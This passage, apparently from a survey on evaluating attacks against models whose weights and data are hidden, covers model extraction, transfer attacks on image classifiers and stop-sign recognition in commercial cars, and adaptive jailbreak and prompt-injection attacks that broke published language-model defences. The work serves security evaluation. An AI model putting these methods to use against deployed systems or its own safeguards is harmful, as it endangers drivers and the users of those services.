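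$$S_{k+1}=S_k\cup\{\,x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x) : x\in S_k\,\}.$$

$F_{O(x)}$ is the stand-in's score for the label the service gave, so the new pictures lie in directions where the stand-in's answer changes quickly. The set doubles each round and reached 6,400 pictures after six. The stand-ins had learned nothing useful when the service was queried with random noise.

The finished stand-in recognised only 67% of MNIST's test digits, yet MetaMind misclassified 78.7% of the digits altered using it. When the attacker started from 150 real MNIST digits instead, MetaMind misclassified 84.2%. Having no pictures from the target's own source therefore lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points. But recognising digits is an easy task, and the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 steps out of 255.

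In a second experiment, on 43 kinds of traffic sign, a stand-in with 60% accuracy produced attacks that transferred about as well as those from two stand-ins with 71% accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't judge a stand-in by its accuracy alone.

### The choice of substitute inputs

Knockoff Nets, a method that Orekondy and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the synthetic pictures with a large public collection that may be unrelated to the target's task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes a re-implementation that used 100,000 ImageNet photographs to imitate classifiers of bird species, everyday objects and eye scans. The imitation worked even though the photographs differed completely from the targets' training data. However, the targets and stand-ins were all fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained network design, which probably made the imitation easier.

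In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of pictures matters. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, and they trained stand-ins on its answers to pictures from other datasets. They report each stand-in's accuracy but not how often it agreed with the target, so the last column gives the possible range of agreement. If the target's accuracy is $a$ and the stand-in's is $b$, the share of test pictures on which they agree must lie between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$.

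| Pictures sent to the target | Stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Possible agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects, same original collection) | 93.5% | 89–98% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 66.6% | 62–71% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% | 33–42% |

An accurate stand-in is easier to build when the target's task is simpler. For a target that classified house numbers, even random inputs produced a stand-in with over 84% accuracy.

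Truong and colleagues then trained a stand-in without a substitute dataset. A generator network makes images on which the stand-in's and the target's outputs differ as much as possible, and the stand-in trains on the target's outputs for those images. The target's gradients are unavailable, so the method estimates them with extra queries. The stand-in reached 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. A camera that takes 20 frames a second would need more than 11 days to record 20 million frames. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that Knockoff Nets needs only thousands of queries, while data-free methods need millions.

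Evaluators have a much easier task if they know what the target's inputs look like. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found that they can then copy the target with few queries, and that adding other pictures helps little. Researchers often give the attacker this knowledge in published experiments without much comment. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which still uses Knockoff Nets as a standard method, divides each dataset into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing. The attacker's pictures therefore come from the same source as the target's, which an outsider can't arrange when attacking a private driving model.

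### What makes an attack transfer

Agreement on ordinary pictures is only a rough guide, because an attack follows the stand-in's gradient. If the evaluator moves a picture a small distance $\epsilon$ along that gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{target}}(x)\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With the target's own weights, $\cos\varphi$ would be 1. At $\cos\varphi=0.1$, the same small change has a tenth of the effect. That is still far better than chance, since two random directions in a 224-by-224 colour picture typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

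Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wrote *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* after trying to test large companies' services and realising that they didn't know the training data, its class balance or the network design. To see how much this matters, they collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google for each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They trained three network designs on each set with four class balances and ran 13,000 tests. Attacks became noticeably less effective when the stand-in and target differed in data source, class balance or design. Bing and Google presumably return fairly similar pictures, so the drop in effectiveness could be larger for a private model.

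In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors of faked faces, allowing changes of up to 9 steps out of 255. With a standard many-step gradient attack, 99.6% of the altered images fooled the detector they were computed on, and 89.8% fooled detectors of other designs. The rate for other designs fell to 66.7% in what the paper calls a cross-dataset test, where the test images came from a second dataset. The stand-ins and targets had still all trained on the same dataset, so the fall does not show what an attacker loses by lacking the target's training data. The success rate also counts images that the detector would have got wrong anyway, and the detectors were much less accurate on the second dataset.

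The same paper shows that the choice of stand-in can make a defence look stronger than it is. Serrano and colleagues retrained each detector on altered images, then tested it on images computed on the undefended detectors. Images computed on the detector's own undefended version fooled it 20.2% of the time, while images computed on other designs fooled it 34.2% of the time. The paper labels the first case white-box, but it is a static attack, and the retrained detector had learned from altered images made in the same way.

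### Defended targets

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks that need no access to the target's weights against eight ImageNet defences. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, changed an ordinary ResNet-50's classification of about 90% of pictures. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and for Swin-L, one of the most robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The stand-in models used for these results were all undefended.

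| Attack | What it uses | Answers changed, ResNet-50 | Answers changed, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square | Queries to the target | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| TREMBA | Stand-ins and queries | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Stand-ins and queries | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | One stand-in | 2.9% | 1.0% |

An evaluator who had only LGV and an undefended stand-in would have reported that the defended ResNet-50's answer stayed the same on 97% of pictures. With access to the ResNet-50's weights, the figure is 56%. Both figures are upper bounds on how often the answer stays the same under every allowed change. The true rate is therefore at most 56%, which makes the 97% figure nearly useless.

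Djilani and colleagues conclude that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most attacks of this kind. That may be true for an attacker limited to these methods, but the defended network still has all the weaknesses that AutoAttack found. Attacks on a defended network also succeed more often when the stand-ins are defended too. With defended stand-ins, BASES changed Swin-L's answer on 12.6% of pictures instead of 1.3%, and a method called GHOST did so on 8.2% instead of 0.5%. Against an undefended network, defended stand-ins reduced success by 35 percentage points on average.

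The likely reason is that the gradients of defended targets align more closely with those of defended stand-ins. Djilani and colleagues found this closer alignment on 1,000 images, even when the network designs were very different.

Ranking defences by their results against transfer attacks can also give the wrong order. One tested defence combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It came second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this happened because the undefended stand-ins resembled its ordinary network.

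*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) confirms the effect of matching in a larger study of nine transfer attacks across 181 models. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Stand-in | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
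|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Defended | 19.3 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

The stand-in model doesn't need the same defence as the target. In the full version of the study, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) used the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model on each dataset as stand-ins, and found that the choice made little difference.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that a company can lose security by revealing that its model has a defence, but in their results this loss is very small. An attacker who picks the best of the nine attacks gains 0.18 points on ImageNet from knowing about the defence, and nothing on CIFAR-10. The finding matters more for evaluation. Evaluators should try both defended and undefended stand-ins, because letting the attacker choose between them multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on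 ImageNet, compared with tests that allow only undefended ones.

Both studies still favour the attacker, because the stand-ins had learned the same classes from the same public dataset as the targets. Fenaux and colleagues describe transfer attacks as needing access to the training data, which they assume is mostly public. That assumption fails for a model whose training data is withheld.

### How much a failed transfer attack proves

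The weight of a failure depends on how often the attack would have worked on a fragile model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a product is as likely to be fragile as robust, and that the transfer attack succeeds on 20% of fragile products and on no robust ones. If it fails, the probability that the product is fragile drops only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5}\approx 44\%.$$

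If the attack worked on 90% of fragile products, a failure would reduce the probability to 9%.

The evaluator can estimate this success rate on a public defended model by running the transfer attack as if the model's weights were secret, then running AutoAttack with the weights and comparing the results. On the defended ResNet-50 above, LGV changed about one answer for every 15 that AutoAttack changed. The stand-in models should be trained on a different dataset from the defended model's, or the estimate will be too high.

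### Traffic-sign attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested transfer attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They put printed patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to keep the cars from recognising them. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which car is which. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs and one recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

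The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between academic models in physical tests. None had public code, so they rebuilt all three. They computed each attack on two stand-in models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, both trained on public datasets to recognise stop signs and speed limit signs. They then tested each version of each attack on five pairs of car and sign, with three runs for each of the 30 combinations. The cars drove at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

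In 28 of the 30 combinations, every run failed. In the other two, every run succeeded, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the car that recognises both kinds of sign. One used RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other SIB computed on YOLOv5. RP2's paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE failed in every combination, although it had the best published record, including a success on an unnamed commercial car.

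Three runs per combination are too few to estimate success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs show only that the success rate is above 37%, and three failures show only that it is below 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results because the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run. They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US sign-recognition systems sold in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts every vehicle sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four.

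### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was no longer visible. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's location, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps one for at most about three seconds.

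To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. Averaging success over frames, as earlier papers did, can therefore be badly misleading. If a patch always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half, it averages 50%, but the car still detects the real sign on every approach, while a fake sign with the same record would always appear.

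For a general measure, divide the approach of length $d$ into $n$ equal stretches, and let $f_i$ be the share of frames in stretch $i$ on which the attack works. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. Wang and colleagues multiply the success rates over all these chances:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

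With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

They measured the three hiding attacks again on academic models, using printed signs outdoors. The table averages results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Weights known: frame average | Weights known: with memory | Transfer: frame average | Transfer: with memory |
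|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 scores higher on unfamiliar models than on the one it was computed for. On that model it worked on only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, and because the score multiplies the success rates across distance ranges, one low rate makes the whole score low. SIB's appearing attack, by contrast, drops from 87.6% with the model's weights to 64.2% as a transfer attack once memory is included. The tests on real cars covered only hiding attacks, so their low success rate doesn't show that the cars resist fake signs.

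Memory also makes some defences more useful than they appear in a frame-by-frame test. Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign, and a filter cuts a hiding attack's success rate at each one from 95% to 80%. The chance of hiding the sign all five times then falls from 77% to 33%. The same filter would do almost nothing against a fake sign, because that attack needs to succeed only once.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on real cars. Their results fit this only partly, because the one car without such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that failed had memory. In the two successful combinations, the patch must have worked at every moment that mattered.

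The speed of the rooftop test may have made the cars look safer than they would be in traffic. Suppose a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and a patch has a 90% success rate at each chance the car gets over the last 30 metres. At 30 mph the car gets about two chances, and by the formula the attack hides the sign 79% of the time. At 5 mph it gets about 13, and the attack hides the sign 24% of the time. But the formula assumes that the chances are independent. If a patch tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, as the all-or-nothing results suggest, speed would matter less.

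### Why the cause stays unknown

The two successes prove that one commercial car misses stop signs with these patches, at least under the conditions tested, whatever its training data was. Wang and colleagues reported these successes to the car's manufacturer. The failures are much harder to interpret, because the dashboard shows the same stop sign whatever caused the attack to fail.

A patch computed on a stand-in model may fail against a commercial car for several reasons. The manufacturer may have trained the network on many dirty and damaged signs, or deliberately on adversarial ones. The car may filter its camera images. Its detector may accept weak evidence of a sign, or its memory of signs already detected may have made up for a missed detection. Or the network may be fragile and the stand-ins too different from it, in which case a patch computed with the network's own weights would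 work. Wang and colleagues could establish the memory because it depends on timing, which outsiders can control. They could also largely rule out map data, because no map would contain a sign they had just put up on a roof. But only the manufacturer could retrain the network to separate the effect of the training data from that of a deliberate defence.

The car that failed may use an older network, or the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but they say that outside tests can't establish the cause. Testing a sign with a random patch of the same size would show whether the car has trouble with any partly covered sign. Partial covering seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because four other adversarial patches on the same sign had no effect.

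Even a full explanation of the network's behaviour would not predict what the car does. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, and simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the sign detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. In the emergency-braking tests on openpilot, fooling the network also did not always lead to a crash.

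### A competition with a hidden model

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at the CVPR computer-vision conference that tested transfer in a more controlled way. In it, 54 teams attacked vision-language models that answered written questions about driving scenes. Each scene had six camera images and a list of questions, such as whether the car should brake. Teams could alter the images and add text to the end of a question.

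In the first phase, the teams attacked a known model, DriveLM-Agent. In the second, 21 teams received 200 new scenes, and the organisers also ran every entry on a model they had kept secret, which turned out to be Dolphins. The final score was the average over both models. For a scene with $N$ questions, the score on one model was

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(100-c_j)\,\bar S\,0.99^{x_j},$$

where $c_j$ is a language model's mark out of 100 for the answer, $\bar S$ is the similarity between the altered and original images, from 0 to 1, and $x_j$ is the number of characters added to the question. Fifty added characters cost about 40% of the score, so several of the leading teams left the questions alone.

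The ranking changed when the attacks were tested on the hidden model. The winner of the first phase finished fifth, and the team in eighteenth place rose to second after switching to methods designed for transfer. The team that rose from fifth to first blurred parts of the images and added distracting characters. Another leading team wrote short phrases across all six views. Written text can mislead any model that can read, so such an attack depends less on one network's gradients.

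The scores are harder to interpret than the ranks. The best score rose from 56.8 in the first phase to 76.6 in the second, although the second was meant to be harder. A weak hidden model could explain this. Unaltered images score 100 minus the model's average mark, so a model that answers badly without any attack gives every team points its attack didn't earn. The leaderboards have no row for unaltered inputs and don't separate the two models. Since no team can score above 100 on DriveLM-Agent, the winner must have scored at least 53 on Dolphins, but part of that may come from mistakes Dolphins makes without an attack. Transfer alone doesn't explain the change in ranks either, because the scenes were new, the teams had changed their methods, and the organisers disqualified two high-scoring teams for not submitting reports.

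The format would suit a company that wants outsiders to test a defence but won't release its model's weights or data. It could keep two versions of the model hidden, one with the defence and one without, and publish separate scores for each, including scores on unaltered inputs. It could then use the weights to attack both versions itself and report how much the outside teams had missed.

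## Language models with undisclosed training data

AI companies disclose little about the data behind their language models, even when they release the weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which provides the newest systematic figures, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. The average score was 41. Five questions concern the training data itself: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it from the description. The average on these was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. The overall average was 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the 100 questions were new, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

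Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their main model. IBM met all five criteria on training data, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only how much data they used, and AI21 Labs met none of the criteria. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some developers disclose more, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

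### Services and downloadable models

The other eight companies in the index offered their main model only as a service. An outsider can send text and read the reply, but cannot see whether the provider filters the model's input or output. The table compares this access with having the weights.

| Task for an outside evaluator | Service reached by queries | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search for attacks by trial and error | Possible | Possible |
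| Follow the model's gradients | Impossible | Possible |
| Test the model and its filters separately | Impossible | Possible, if the filters are public too |
| Repeat a test on an identical model | Only while the provider leaves it unchanged | Possible |
| Search the training data for test prompts | Impossible | Impossible |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries alone can miss rare failures, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper proposes secure arrangements that let auditors run any computation on a model but not copy it.

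*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about queries. It treats them as the minimum an audit needs and points out that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, because a harmful answer from a live service proves that the whole system failed, including its filters, while failing to find one through queries proves little.

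### What counts as a successful attack

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes.

Robust accuracy for images is defined using a set of allowed changes and a correct answer, neither of which carries over easily to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on why research on adversarial robustness makes so little progress, that pixel changes are limited because the correct answer depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer, so it is not an attack on an image classifier. Instructions for building a bomb, however, are unacceptable whatever the prompt was,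 so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. This leaves no distance between prompts with which to define a certified radius. Some prompts should still not count as attacks, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the prompt already contains.

Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Prompt injections are often easier to score than jailbreaks, because an evaluator can check whether the model took an unauthorised action, such as sending an email.

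Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can also just try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A success rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many attempts the attacker had.

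### Errors by the judge

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most studies use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. The formula above also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the attacker makes 1,000 attempts per request, the evaluator will record a successful attack on 63% of requests even if the target model never gives a harmful answer.

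*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that this happens in practice, particularly with an attack that tries up to 10,000 variants of each prompt. The study compared the verdicts of four published judges with human labels for 6,642 answers. The judges were on average only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of harmful and harmless answers. People had labelled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do much better on a random sample of answers, but the flagged answers determine a reported success rate.

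Judges can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked judges against human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, and a recall of 0.974, meaning that it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones. Three general-purpose models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65. The measured and true success rates are related by

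$$\text{measured rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If these figures carried over to a test in which 40% of the answers were harmful, the trained classifier would label 47% of all answers harmful. The general-purpose judge with the best recall would label about 30% harmful, and the one with the worst recall about 3%.

Both papers recommend correcting the measured rate for the judge's precision. This removes false alarms, but evaluators also have to divide by recall to account for the harmful answers that the judge missed. They should label a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from the test itself, because precision and recall change with the attack and the model. Precision and recall may also change when a defence is added, if it changes how the model writes. In the worst case, the defence is itself an output filter much like the judge, and Rando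 and colleagues note that it can then score almost perfectly because it blocks exactly the answers that the judge would have flagged.

Human labels are better but not perfect. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine people labelled the same 40 answers. Their agreement, where 1 is complete agreement, was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on how much the answer would help someone do harm and 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A single reviewer labelled the other 819 answers used to calibrate the benchmark's automated judge.

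### Services that change between tests

A provider can retrain a model, adjust a filter or block particular prompts between two tests, often without telling anyone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models for this reason and because submitting harmful text often led to account suspensions, which could bias the results by cutting some runs short. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a log of changes, but six published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. An evaluator can avoid the problem for two of the six, DeepSeek and Meta, by keeping a copy of the weights.

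When a model is offered as a service, an evaluator can check whether it has changed by sending a fixed set of prompts before and after the main test. Suppose 20 of 200 prompts get a harmful answer before the test and 6 of 200 afterwards. The drop is 7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 12, treating the two runs as independent), so the service has probably changed. The evaluator still can't tell whether the provider changed the weights or a filter, or only blocked these prompts. Testing new attacks would help rule out the last possibility.

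A comparison between two settings of a service, such as with and without an optional filter, is easier to protect from updates made during the test. If the evaluator alternates between the settings query by query, an update affects both about equally.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers have tested most published defences for language models only against a fixed list of known attack prompts, or against a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

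Each automated attack ran a loop that proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they checked the successes by hand in case an attack had only exploited a flaw in the scoring. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed injections, but over 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, an attack designed without knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used this knowledge succeeded 95%.

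One of the 12 defences was Model Armor, a closed commercial filter from Google, which Nasr and colleagues tested in front of the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time here, without access to either product's training data. However, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Finding a successful attack would be harder if the service returned only a refusal. The success rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the tests followed each original paper's procedure.

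Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the study, so the competition was close to a provider-run test, although its organisers were members of HackAPrompt and did not work for any of the three companies. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the fixed attacks never succeeded. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it does not show that a single expert would beat the search.

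Some providers also invite outsiders to attack the real service. According to the transparency index, OpenAI has a public programme that rewards people for reporting vulnerabilities in its main model. Such a programme can reveal serious failures, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because participants report only the attacks that worked.

### Testing a defence on a different model

An outsider who can't run a defence on the deployed model may test it on a downloadable stand-in instead. How much the result says about the deployed model depends on the defence. A filter that reads the prompt works the same way in front of any model, so a prompt that gets past it on the stand-in will get past it on the deployed model too. The attack also needs the model to comply:

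$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer})=\Pr(\text{prompt passes})\times\Pr(\text{model complies}\mid\text{prompt passes}).$$

Suppose 90% of the attack prompts pass the filter. If the stand-in complies with 80% of those and the deployed model with 20%, the attack succeeds 72% of the time in the test but only 18% of the time against the deployed model. The test correctly shows that the filter is weak, but it overestimates the danger of these particular prompts. An attacker who searched for new prompts using the deployed model might raise the 18% considerably.

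Even the first conclusion is uncertain for defences that add instructions to the prompt, because they depend on how well the model follows instructions. If a defence retrains the model, the result from the stand-in model was measured on different weights from the target's.

No published study appears to have attacked the same defence on both a deployed service and a downloadable stand-in and measured the difference. The MLCommons benchmark gives some idea of how large it could be. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight downloadable models, first unaltered and then disguised using 11 known attack methods. The share of unsafe answers rose 7.6 percentage points, from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it was close to zero for the five larger ones, three of which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. An evaluator who used a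 small model as a stand-in for a large one could have misjudged the effect of the attacks by 20 points.

Model size may not explain all of this, because the developers of these models also used different safety training, and Maple and colleagues had chosen the attack settings partly for their success on one of the three small models. Maple and colleagues suggest that some of the large models may have refused because they recognised the disguise, regardless of the request inside it. The results therefore don't show that the large models are robust, since an adaptive attacker would look for a disguise that the model doesn't recognise.

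### Repeating safety training on public data

Developers typically train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on instructions paired with suitable answers, including refusals. An outsider with the weights can repeat the second stage using public instructions. As with adversarially trained image models, the result is evidence about a new model and about the training method. The evaluator also needs a control trained only on harmless instructions. The developer's private data might cover more languages, more subjects and newer attacks, so the same method could work better when the developer uses it.

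The training set can also depend on the model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) builds its jailbreak data from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It keeps only the cases where the model refuses the plain request but answers a disguised version. This leaves 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refuses. Anyone who repeats this method on a stand-in model therefore has different training data as well as different weights, even if they start with the same requests.

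The same study compares training on up-to-date answers with training on answers from an older model, such as training Gemma 3 on answers from Google's Gemma 2. This comparison isolates one way an outsider's data may differ from a developer's. It does not test the effect of different requests, since the requests come from HarmBench in both cases.

Researchers could measure the effect of the training data directly in a fully open model, such as the Swiss one. They would train one copy on the developer's own safety data and another on public instructions, then attack both adaptively. The measured difference would apply only to that model, but similar results from several open models would give outsiders a rough correction for closed ones.

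More data may not fix the main weakness, though. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained the model on attack examples. They compare these defences with adversarial training for images, which has also failed when the attacks were fixed in advance. An outsider who repeats safety training with a fixed set of attacks may therefore get a weak defence for reasons unrelated to the developer's private data.

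### Benchmark prompts in the hidden data

Developers have good reason to train on public collections of harmful requests, and evaluators test on the same collections. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 HarmBench requests and tests on 100 others, which is a proper split within one study. But if a company trained a released model this way, an evaluator who later drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random would pick, on average, 25 that the model had already learned to refuse, and the other 75 would have the same format. Published attack prompts can also end up in the training data, so the model may have learned to recognise the way an attack disguises a request as well as the request itself.

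As with images, such leaks can make a defence look stronger on a fixed test than it is, but they don't invalidate a successful attack. Detecting a leak without access to the training data is difficult, because membership inference needs comparison texts that are new to the model but otherwise similar to the suspected ones. Rando and colleagues point out that such texts rarely exist for language models. Texts collected after training differ in other ways, and a model can learn a passage from copies or summaries without being trained on the original.

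Private prompts avoid some of these problems. AILuminate, the safety benchmark from which MLCommons developed its jailbreak test, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. If the division is random, comparing a model's results on the two sets can reveal whether the public prompts leaked into its training data. For example, if a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of 1,000 public prompts and 9% of 1,000 private ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 6 percentage points. The model has probably trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, since a random division means that the private prompts did not come from a harder source.

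MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the configuration of its automated judge, so most outsiders can't repeat its results, although authorised auditors can review the evidence. Sending private prompts to a hosted service also gives the provider a copy, and Wan and colleagues note that developers have used customers' data for training. Unless the provider agrees not to keep the prompts, an evaluator should assume that the provider's next model may have been trained on them. An evaluator who can download the weights can avoid this by running the test offline.

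The alternative is to keep writing new prompts. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) automates this by running existing attacks on a few development models and selecting the most effective prompts. Evaluators can rerun the process whenever the old prompts may have leaked. The selected prompts also worked well on 13 models not used in the selection, including proprietary ones. Selecting prompts this way makes success rates higher than they would be for typical attack prompts, and it may favour weaknesses that the development models share. Every model gets the same prompts, which makes comparisons fair, but a model that resists all of them may still fail on others.
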